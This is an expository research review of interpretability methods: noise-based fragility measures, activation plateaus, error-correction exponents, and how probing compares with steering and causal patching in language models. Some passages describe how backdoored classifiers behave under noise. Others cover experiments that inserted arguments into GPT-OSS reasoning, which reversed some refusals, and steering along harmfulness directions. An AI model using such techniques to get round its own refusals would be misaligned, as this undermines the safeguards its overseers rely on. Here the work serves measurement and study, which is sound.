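Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add independent Gaussian noise after every activation function in an image classifier at once. They run each image up to 1,000 times and count how often the model predicts each class. An image's escape noise is the lowest noise level $\sigma$ at which the model predicts its original class in no more than half of the runs. This measure needs no labels and gives a value for each input, whereas critical noise gives one value for a whole test set. Escape noise would be useless for a linear probe with two classes, because noise never lowers the frequency of a correct prediction all the way to 50%.

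Ren and colleagues found that escape noise fell steadily as the share of random labels in the training data rose. Noise in the input or the weights showed no consistent trend. Over ordinary training, escape noise stayed roughly flat while the network's average confidence rose, so the two measure different things, but this doesn't show that escape noise detects something confidence misses. The noise also isn't scaled to the size of the activations.

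At much higher noise levels, the output no longer depends on the image. Ren and colleagues prove this for networks of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. For a fixed draw of noise, the class scores are

$$s(x) = \sigma u + e(x), \qquad |e_k(x)| \le C,$$

where $u$ depends on the weights and the noise but not on the image $x$, and the bound $C$ doesn't depend on $\sigma$. Let $\delta$ be the lead of the highest entry of $u$ over the second highest. The image can change the gap between two scores by at most $2C$, so the same class wins for every image once

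$$\sigma > \frac{2C}{\delta}.$$

With $C = 10$ and $\delta = 0.5$, that happens above 40. A new draw of noise may produce a different winner, but each class's frequency of winning approaches the same value for all images. Ren and colleagues also call this threshold $\sigma^*$, although it is unrelated to critical noise. At critical noise, a probe can still extract a little information about the sentence, whereas beyond the APEX threshold the predicted class contains no information about the image.

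Predictions under very strong noise reflect a property of the network. An attacker can give a network a backdoor by training it to predict a target class whenever a certain pattern appears in the image. Under very strong noise, backdoored convolutional networks predicted the target class in the vast majority of runs, while normal ones spread their predictions over many classes. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where predictions spread out again as noise increased further.

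### Plateaus around real activations

Research on language models started from a prediction based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Each active feature therefore interferes slightly with the others. If ten active features each overlap by 0.05 with an inactive one, the inactive feature can read as 0.5 when it should be 0.

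Such errors would build up over many layers. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs layers that correct them, which lets a deep network compute with far more features than it has dimensions. If language models do something similar, later layers should suppress small disturbances.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated an early activation in GPT-2 small towards random directions, keeping its length fixed, and compared the model's next-word probabilities with the originals. When they started from real activations, the probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They found no such plateau when they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution.

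They also reported that the output changed sooner when they pushed an activation towards another real activation than towards an artificial one. They took this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to feature directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that comparison. A push from activation $x$ towards activation $y$ has direction $y - x$, so it also removes part of $x$, which has a large effect. When they instead used the difference between two other activations, real and artificial directions had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in the result on directions, though the finding of plateaus has held up better.

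Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word, the output of a small Qwen2 model stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. They call the regions where the output barely changes stable regions. When the prompts differed only in one word, "mist" or "dust", the output changed gradually, which suggests that both activations lay in the same region.

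Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps in output were sharper in larger models and later in training. Models with random weights showed almost no jumps. Training therefore makes the output less fragile close to real activations and more fragile at the boundaries between regions, so a single robustness score for the layer could fail to show either change. Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in several other model families but not in Gemma.

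*Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) clarifies where the plateaus come from. In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus became flatter and the boundaries sharper with each additional layer between the disturbance and the measurement. Holding the feed-forward blocks' outputs constant removed the plateaus, but doing the same to the attention blocks had little effect.

Small corrections can add up over several layers. Let $t$ be a point's position between two activations, from 0 to 1, and suppose each layer replaces it with $3t^2 - 2t^3$. Over three layers, a point at 0.3 moves to 0.22, 0.12 and 0.04, while one at 0.6 moves to 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80. Points on opposite sides of the midpoint move apart, although no single layer moves them far.

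### Testing two directions at once

Plateaus show that a model resists small disturbances, but the error-correction theory predicts more specifically that the model should suppress disturbances spread over many features more than those along a single feature. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the most direct test of this prediction so far.

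Their main model is Gemma-2-9B. They disturb the activation of a prompt's last token at layer 2 and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. To keep length from affecting the result, they rotate the activation $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards a direction $d$:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a\rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ at right angles to $a$. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the median response over 30 short prompts exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the weaker direction's largest response. A single threshold for all pairs didn't work because some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately.

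They then rotate towards mixtures of two directions, after making the two perpendicular. A mixing angle $\varphi$ of 0° gives only the first direction, 90° gives only the second, and 45° is an equal mixture. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles of the single directions, they fit the angle $\alpha$ for each mixture with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

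This curve is a superellipse. It is an ellipse when $p = 2$, and it bulges towards a rectangle as $p$ grows.

Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°. For an equal mixture, the equation gives $\sin\alpha = 0.5 \times 2^{1/2 - 1/p}$.

| Exponent p | Equal mixture breaks the plateau at |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30.0° |
| 2.3 | 31.5° |
| 3 | 34.1° |
| 4 | 36.5° |
| Infinite | 45.0° |

At $p = 2$, a push along a mixture of the two directions has the same effect as an equally long push along either one. The response depends on the sum of the squared components, which by Pythagoras is the squared length of the push, whichever perpendicular axes one chooses. Pushes along the wealth and gender directions, for example, would have the same effect as equally long pushes along the two directions halfway between them. At $p = 4$, a push of length 1 along one direction contributes 1. Split equally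 between the two, it contributes 1/4 in each, or 1/2 in total, so the mixture needs a longer push to produce the same response.

With $p = 2$, a network can't respond more to every feature than to every mixture of features, even if it is more sensitive to some features than others. Its response to a mixture of two features depends on a weighted average of their sensitivities, so a push that mixes a strong feature with a weak one always affects the output more than an equally long push along the weak one alone. Such a network also has at most as many independent sensitive directions as dimensions, while superposition requires more features than that. An exponent above 2 removes both restrictions.

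### What the exponents show

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of candidate feature with three controls. The first kind, contrastive directions, are average differences between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second kind comes from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers, and the third comes from a sparse autoencoder. The controls are principal directions, random directions, and average differences between randomly paired activations.

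| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Randomly paired differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal directions | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions. Randomly paired differences reflect the spread of real activations without subtracting the original one, so this control avoids the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim found. Rotating contrastive directions towards random ones lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0. The contrastive exponent stayed above 2 in all six models, which came from different families, and when the layer, threshold, prompt source or response measure changed. The evidence for MELBO is weaker because its interval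 almost reaches 2 and overlaps the one for randomly paired differences.

The effect is consistent but small. At an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% longer than either direction alone.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested the method on a small artificial network that removes noise from its input and whose true features are known. It has 1,024 units and 4 to 16 times as many features. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 for true features and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The exponents in language models might therefore be low because contrastive directions match the real features imperfectly. But the artificial network has only two layers, and its units cube their outputs, which suppresses small signals by design. The test shows that the method can detect this kind of error correction,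 but it doesn't show that language models use it.

### Is it error correction?

Feature-specific error correction predicts an exponent above 2, but other mechanisms might also produce one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus may reflect a general robustness that models learn in training. Alternatively, real activations may lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, and later layers may push nearby activations back onto it. Neither explanation requires features to have fixed directions throughout the activation space.

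In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by adding up sparse-autoencoder features. These activations didn't have plateaus like those around real ones. Either the autoencoder's features aren't the ones the model uses, or adding up the right features isn't enough to produce a plateau.

Better evidence that later layers cancel disturbances comes from *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), which tracked a vector that experimenters added partway through a model. Over later layers, the disturbed activation's direction moved back towards that of the undisturbed one, and the disturbance's size along the added vector shrank. Growth in the activations could explain the change in direction, because it makes a fixed disturbance relatively smaller, but it can't explain the shrinkage. *LLM Layers Immediately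 Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that, in five of seven model families, layers partly cancel each other even without a disturbance.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, drew a circle through two activations, passed its points through several layers and measured how far neighbouring points spread apart. They usually found a barrier between two real activations, a stretch where the layers pulled points apart. Two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones generally shared one basin, a region that the layers compress. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98 in three models.

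As artificial activations passed through more layers, their lengths also began to change the way real activations' lengths do. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the layers moving the activations towards more natural regions. The result supports error correction in a broad sense, but it fits the curved-surface and feature-based explanations equally well.

Repeating the mixture test around artificial activations could help distinguish the two explanations. If contrastive directions still had exponents above 2 there, they would be special even away from real activations, as the feature explanation requires.

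Even if that explanation is right, a direction with a high exponent isn't necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximized the exponent and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

### What isotropic noise misses

Walking Noise, APEX and critical noise all use isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction. This matters little for a linear probe, because its margins also give the size of the smallest targeted perturbation that would change its prediction. A noise test doesn't give that size for the model's output, because the output may depend on many unknown directions and the layers between it and the disturbed activations aren't linear.

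Suppose a layer has 2,048 coordinates and activations with a length of about 45, and the output changes whenever a perturbation moves the activation by more than 4.5 along any of 20 perpendicular directions. A push aimed along one of these directions can then change the output with about a tenth of the activation's length. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate is about as long as the activation, but it changes the output only about once in 7,000 draws. To change the output half the time, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 2.1, which makes it about 21 times as long as the aimed push.

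In a second layer, 1,000 directions matter, and it takes a push of 7.2 along any one of them to change the output. Noise changes the output half the time at the same standard deviation of 2.1, so the two layers appear equally robust in the noise test. But an aimed push has to be 60% larger to change the output in the second layer than in the first. The noise test averages over random directions, so it can't distinguish a few very sensitive directions from many moderately sensitive ones.

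In real networks, too, random noise has to be far larger than an aimed push to change the output. Franceschi and colleagues found roughly the same square-root ratio for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as for a linear probe.

An exponent above 2 should widen the gap between single features and random directions, because a random direction is a mixture of many features. But the exponent estimated from pairs of directions poorly predicts how much the gap widens. In the artificial network with 8,192 features, single features broke the plateau at a push of about 4.2 and an equal mixture of two at 4.7, which fits an exponent of about 3. If the same formula held for all the features at once, a random direction would need a push of about 15, but the measured value was 5.9.

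In GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim found that random perturbations with the same covariance as real activations changed the output more than isotropic perturbations of equal length, so noise with that covariance would be a harder test. But this noise still spreads over many directions. To learn whether the output is fragile, an experimenter also has to perturb the activations along individual candidate directions and report the most sensitive ones separately from the average.

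## Fragility compared with causal interventions

Critical noise can't show whether the model uses the property that the probe detects, because the rest of the network never processes the noise. In an appendix to the fragility paper, Reblitz-Richardson describes probing accuracy, causal contribution and fragility as three functionals of one representation, or three ways of turning its geometry into a number, and says that a complete picture of how a representation develops needs all three.

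For a linear probe, accuracy and critical noise depend only on the margins, whereas causal contribution also depends on the later layers. Two networks can have identical activations at one layer but different weights after it. Any measure computed only from that layer's activations then has the same value in both networks, even if only one of them uses the property.

### Four layers with perfect probes

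Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is positive for morally loaded sentences and negative for neutral ones, and a probe classifies sentences by its sign. The second is +5 or −5 depending on the topic, which is the same for a sentence containing "betrayed" and its twin containing "greeted". The network answers with one of two words. If the network uses the moral property, the sign of the first coordinate determines the answer, and otherwise the sign of the second does.

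The table compares two interventions. One patches in the twin's activation, and the other moves the activation a distance of 1 towards the opposite moral class.

| Layer | First coordinate | Probe accuracy | Critical noise | Answers changed by patching | Answers changed by a push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust and used | ±5 | 100% | 19.7 | 100% | 0% |
| Robust and unused | ±5 | 100% | 19.7 | 0% | 0% |
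| Fragile and used | ±0.5 | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile and unused | ±0.5 | 100% | 2.0 | 0% | 0% |

Identifying all four layers takes both critical noise, which separates the robust layers from the fragile ones, and patching, which separates the layers the network uses from those it doesn't. Accuracy doesn't distinguish any of them. The push changes answers only in the fragile layer that the network uses. In the robust layer that the network uses, the push moves a sentence from −5 to −4, which doesn't change the answer, so an experimenter who tried nothing else would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the property.

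A weak signal can matter as much as a strong one because later weights can amplify it. For example, a coordinate of ±0.5 with a weight of 10 contributes as much to the next layer as a coordinate of ±5 with a weight of 1.

Critical noise describes the network's output if the network uses the same direction as the probe. Noise of level 2 in the fragile, used layer leaves the network's answer unchanged about 60% of the time, the same rate as for the probe's prediction. In the fragile, unused layer, it leaves the answer unchanged 99% of the time. But telling these two kinds of layer apart requires an intervention.

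### Strong signals without a use, and weak ones with one

In the three-digit network that Geiger and colleagues built in 2021, a probe can read $i+j$ from a unit whose output weight is zero. This is the simplest case of information that a network encodes but doesn't use. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 100 would make the gaps between its values 100 times as large. The sum would then remain readable under 100 times as much noise, but the unit would still have no effect on the network's output.

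Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, looked for information that four image classifiers trained on photographs contained but did not use. They sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by how selectively they responded to a class and by their average activity. They trained a probe on each group, then set the group's outputs to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

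Probes did best on the most selective groups. Some of these groups responded to every class except the target, and deleting them had no effect on whether the network recognised the target. Deleting units that were both selective for the target and highly active impaired recognition most. In one layer of AlexNet, deleting such units moved "bookcase" nearly 300 places down the ranking.

This hints that the size of a signal may carry some information about its use. Tiwari and colleagues found something similar in a language model. The features most aligned with their truth probe overlapped only about 12% with the features the model was most sensitive to, but taking activation statistics into account recovered many more of the latter. Hayne's result has another possible explanation, though, because zeroing a very active unit is a larger edit than zeroing a less active one.

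There is also good evidence that networks use some signals they represent only weakly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, so both mattered equally to the output, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the hard one.

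To confirm that the network used both representations, Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference in activation between inputs with and without a feature, and added multiples of it to the activations. This could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other. Flipping the hard feature took a much smaller edit, which they note might affect how robust each feature is. They ran this check on only one network, but it provides real examples of a robust feature that the network uses (the easy one) and a fragile feature that it also uses (the hard one).

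If two features each have two equally common values and the first accounts for nine times as much variance as the second, the first feature's classes are three times as far apart. A probe that uses the direction between the classes then has three times the margin and three times the critical noise, provided that the classes have little internal spread.

In the same networks, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after accuracy on it had saturated, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. A feature's margin can therefore grow while the network's answers about that feature stay the same.

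### Causal and probing peaks in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson's evidence for three separate functions comes from three checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. The causal measure adapts causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. In the original method, an experimenter corrupts the input, restores the clean activation at one point in the network, and records how much of the original output returns.

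| Training step | Layer with the largest causal effect | Layer with the best probe | Mean causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 705,000 | 5 | 19 | 7.84 |
| 1,414,000 | 0 | 10 | 7.95 |

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model stores moral information in the middle layers and uses it in the early ones. Raw critical noise at the last checkpoint is highest in the late layers, so the three measures point to three different parts of the network. Each location has a simpler explanation, however, so this pattern supports the claim less strongly than it seems to.

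The late peak in critical noise may mostly reflect activation scale, as it did in the smaller model. The probing peak is unstable because accuracy is close to 100% in many layers, so a new random seed can change which layer scores highest. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this instability and describes the peak only as "mid-network". The probing layer in the middle row also comes from a different checkpoint, at step 668,000. The causal tracer has no specificity control, so it is unknown whether changes unrelated to morality would peak in the same place. For these reasons, the appendix presents the comparison as exploratory, not as evidence for the paper's main thesis.

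The early causal peak may be nearly automatic. "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" differ in one word, so before the first layer their activations differ only at that word's position. Replacing the activation there is the same as replacing the word, so it has the full effect on the output whatever the word means. The attention blocks then copy information about the word to later positions. In deeper layers, replacing the activation at the original position leaves those copies in place, so it usually has less effect. Replacing the activations at every position wouldn't solve this problem, because it would have the full effect at every layer.

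A control would be to trace sentence pairs with no moral contrast, such as "She painted the fence" and "She measured the fence". If their causal effect also peaked at layer 0, the peak would not be specific to moral information.

The numbers also fit poorly with the appendix's statement that all three measures keep changing through training. The mean causal effect rose by just over 1% after step 705,000, halfway through the run.

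### A signal that grows while steering does nothing

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compares probing and steering on a much larger scale. It covers 48 checkpoints, eight from each of six Pythia models ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It uses four kinds of task, all controlled contrasts between answers, some with distracting cues or a learned bias towards the wrong answer.

Probes had an AUC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 in every model. Xun then added the probe's direction $\hat w$, scaled to length 1, to the activation:

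$$a \leftarrow a + \lambda \hat w.$$

The outcome measure was how much steering changed the designated answer's lead over the best alternative. In 43 of the 48 combinations, the effect at $\lambda = 1$ was less than two standard deviations from the average effect of random directions of the same length. Four of the other five effects were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two effects outside the two-standard-deviation range, so there is little evidence that steering worked.

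Some of these null results are unsurprising because the models couldn't yet do the tasks. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the answer's lead predicted the correct label with an AUC of only 0.52 early in training, rising to 0.91 at the last checkpoint. The null results are also less precise in large models. A random push typically changed the answer's lead by 0.033 in the largest model, about eight times as much as in the smallest. No effect of the probe direction exceeded 0.016 in any model.

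Over the same period, the signal along the probe direction grew between 2-fold and 57-fold, depending on the model. Xun measures this signal as headroom, the root-mean-square size of the activation's component along $\hat w$. In the largest model, headroom rose from 0.038 to 2.16.

Xun didn't measure critical noise, but if headroom grew because the classes moved apart, raw critical noise would have risen by a similar factor while steering remained ineffective. The layers would then have become more robust without the model using the property more. But headroom isn't the same as margin. It also grows if all activations get larger, or if both classes shift in the same direction. In the first case normalized critical noise would stay flat, and in the second even raw critical noise would.

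#### Was the intervention too weak?

Xun anticipates the objection that a stronger method would have found an effect, and replies that the weak edit was deliberate. Pushing along the probe's own direction most directly tests whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering, and using the same edit everywhere makes models and checkpoints comparable. The effect also stayed flat at every strength tested. Xun limits the conclusion to edits of activations at run time, excluding changes to the weights and trained interventions.

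The flat curves are a good answer if the strongest push was large compared with the signal. At $\lambda = 1$, it was large only early in training. In the largest model, a push of length 1 was 26 times the headroom at step 1,000 but less than half the headroom at the end of training. The early push could have taken activations far outside their normal range, which might explain why some effects were negative. The late push could have been too small to change anything, as with the layer described above that is robust but still used. Activation plateaus make this explanation for the late result more plausible.

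Xun also divides the effect by headroom and finds a ratio of at most 0.11% in the three largest models at the end of training. The ratio adds little, because it would fall whenever headroom grew, even if the effect of the push stayed constant.

A more serious problem is that the probe's direction may be the wrong one to push along. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) distinguishes the difference between the class averages, $\Delta\mu$, from the direction that separates the classes best, which under standard assumptions is

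$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. The two can differ greatly if some coordinates help the probe only by cancelling noise in others.

Suppose the first coordinate of a layer is $y+n$ and the second is $n$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the property and $n$ is an unrelated quantity. A probe with weights $(1,-1)$ recovers $y$ perfectly. If the next layer adds the two coordinates, it receives $y+2n$, so it uses the property. But a push of any size along the probe's weights raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount, which leaves the sum unchanged. A push along the first coordinate, where the classes differ, would change the sum.

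*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions that have a large effect on later computation. The restricted probes were slightly less accurate than unrestricted ones, with a median of 90.4% against 93.8%, but were better at steering the models. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma, and the restricted probes often steered about as well as the difference between class averages.

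Steering can also succeed with directions learned from labelled activations. *The Confidence Manifold* pushed activations in six instruction-tuned models along directions associated with correct answers, by up to 25% of the average activation's length. In Qwen2-7B, the strongest pushes in opposite directions gave results 9.1 percentage points apart on 617 held-out questions. In all six models, the effect exceeded that of control directions by at least 4 points. This doesn't contradict Xun's results, because the models were finished and the tasks were different, but it shows that Xun's null results don't hold for every readable direction.

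Probe quality may matter too. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions associated with a model giving up its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to establish a threshold, and poor probe quality can't explain Xun's null results, since those probes were nearly perfect.

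Xun found a weaker version of the same pattern in a replication on two sizes of OLMo-2. Xun's rules, set in advance, capped the rating of a replication with so few models at "weak".

### How causal measures fail

A faulty causal intervention can put a layer in the wrong row of the table above. Canby and colleagues measured two such faults with sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door". BERT had to fill in the verb, which should agree with "boy". Each intervention changed or removed the subject's grammatical number in the representation, and the researchers checked the result with separate probes trained on different sentences.

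Completeness $C$ is 1 if these probes give exactly the intended result for the subject, and selectivity $S$ is 1 if their predictions for the other noun, "keys", don't change. Reliability is $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either $C$ or $S$ is low. The table shows four of the six methods in BERT's final layer, each at the strength that gives it the highest reliability.

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
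|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Takes a small step that changes a nonlinear probe's prediction | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a small subspace that linear probes need | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

An incomplete edit can make a property that the model uses look unused. An unselective edit can cause the opposite mistake, because damage to some other property may change the output. INLP, which removes a property, relies on the same probes as AlterRep but scores only a third as high on completeness. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because no real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Removal therefore creates activations unlike any used to train the probes that check the edit, and its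 low score may partly reflect how those probes behave on unfamiliar inputs.

Reliability also varies with depth. The three methods based on nonlinear probes were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. If a researcher uses one method in every layer, differences in its reliability can look like differences in how much the model uses the property. Differences in activation scale can similarly distort comparisons of raw critical noise across layers.

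#### Outcomes with no room to move

Even an edit that works has no visible effect if the outcome is already at its limit. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched requests in Llama-3.1-8B to change how harmful their content appeared. The effect on refusal was erratic, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The same swap consistently changed the model's moral judgments, so the swap worked. Llama already refused 83 to 100% of the harmful requests, which left little room for refusal to increase.

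A similar problem affected an experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, in which Reblitz-Richardson inserted text into the model's reasoning to argue that a request was harmless. The text reversed 0 of 7 refusals, which suggested that such arguments couldn't work. In a later test with a series of increasingly strong arguments, the strongest reversed 6 of 10 refusals.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a bit of information that a probe could decode perfectly but that small steering doses didn't affect. One of the trained models gave no truthful answers on the relevant trials at any dose. With 1,000 trials per condition, this result puts an upper bound of 0.3 percentage points on the effect on answers. It doesn't show whether steering brought the model closer to answering truthfully without changing its answers.

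#### Patching after the decision

The choice of layer also matters, because a patch can come after the model's output is effectively determined. When Reblitz-Richardson removed harmful content from Llama's activations, the refusal measure fell by 0.20 at layer 14 but by only 0.014 at layer 16. The same kind of patch lowered it by 0.62 at layer 16 in OLMo-3. A comparison at layer 16 therefore seemed to show that harmful content could make Llama refuse but that removing the content couldn't reverse the refusal. Most of the difference between the models disappeared at layer 12, before the output was determined in either model.

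A probe cannot show whether the model still uses the information it detects. Information about harm may remain readable, with a wide margin, long after the model has finished using it. A causal test of one layer supports a conclusion about that layer, not the whole model.

#### Missing random directions

A large push in almost any direction can change a model's output, so steering experiments need random pushes of the same length for comparison. Reblitz-Richardson first found, without a random control, that steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 23% of Llama's replies and 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's. In a later test on 100 items in Llama, the harmfulness direction reversed no replies, whether the push was half as long as the activation or equally long. Across 20 random directions, the 95th percentile of the reversal rate was 61% at the shorter length and 83% at the longer one. The original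 Llama result therefore failed its control, and Reblitz-Richardson didn't retest the Qwen result.

Even a correct causal score can leave out what a unit does. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, a network adds the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 2. One hidden unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. A standard attribution method gives both units a score of 7, although they represent sums of different inputs.

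### Could margins set the size of an edit?

Several of these failures depend on the size of the edit. An edit that is too small can make a property the network uses look unused, and one that is too large can damage other properties. Fragility might help in choosing the size, because critical noise reflects the average margin, which gives a natural unit for measuring it.

If a sentence's margin is $m$, a push of $2m$ along the probe's direction moves its representation to the same distance on the other side of the boundary. In the four invented layers, the push is 10 for the robust layers and 1 for the fragile ones. Scaling the push this way changes every answer in the two used layers and none in the two unused ones, which corrects the error from the fixed push of 1.

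By the same calculation, Xun's fixed push may have been far from a suitable size. If headroom in the largest Pythia model came entirely from the separation between classes, a push of $2m$ would have a length of about 0.08 at step 1,000 and 4.3 at the end of training. A push of length 1 would be about 13 times too large at step 1,000 and less than a quarter of the required size at the end.

Margins could also help predict the side effects of an edit. If another property's probe has cosine similarity $c$ with the direction of the push, a push of length $2m$, where $m$ is the target property's margin, moves activations by $2m|c|$ along that probe's direction. Suppose $c = 0.2$ and the other property has a margin of 1. If the target's margin is 0.5, the activations move by 0.2 along the other probe's direction, which is too little to change its answer. If the target's margin is 5, they move by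 2, which is enough to change the answer if the movement is towards the boundary. On this reasoning, a fragile property should be easier to edit selectively than a robust one.

The margins suit this purpose better than critical noise because they give a separate length for each sentence. However, they don't determine which direction to push in. In the example where the next layer adds $y+n$ and $n$, a push along the probe's weights has no effect at any length.

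Existing studies set edit sizes in other ways. Xun reports effects for a push of fixed length, and *The Confidence Manifold* sets the length as a share of the activation's length. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* instead compares directions after adjusting the edits so that each changes the model's next-word probabilities on neutral sentences by the same small amount, measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence. This makes the side effects on neutral text comparable, but the matched edits may still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

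These experiments don't show whether margins would be a better guide to edit size, but the Pythia checkpoints would allow a direct test. An experimenter could push activations by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the margin, first along the probe's direction and then along the difference between class averages, with pushes of the same lengths in random directions as controls. If the model's answers began to change at about the same multiple at every checkpoint, margins would be useful for setting edit sizes. If pushes of several margins still had no effect along either direction, on tasks the model could do and with answers free to change, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the signal.
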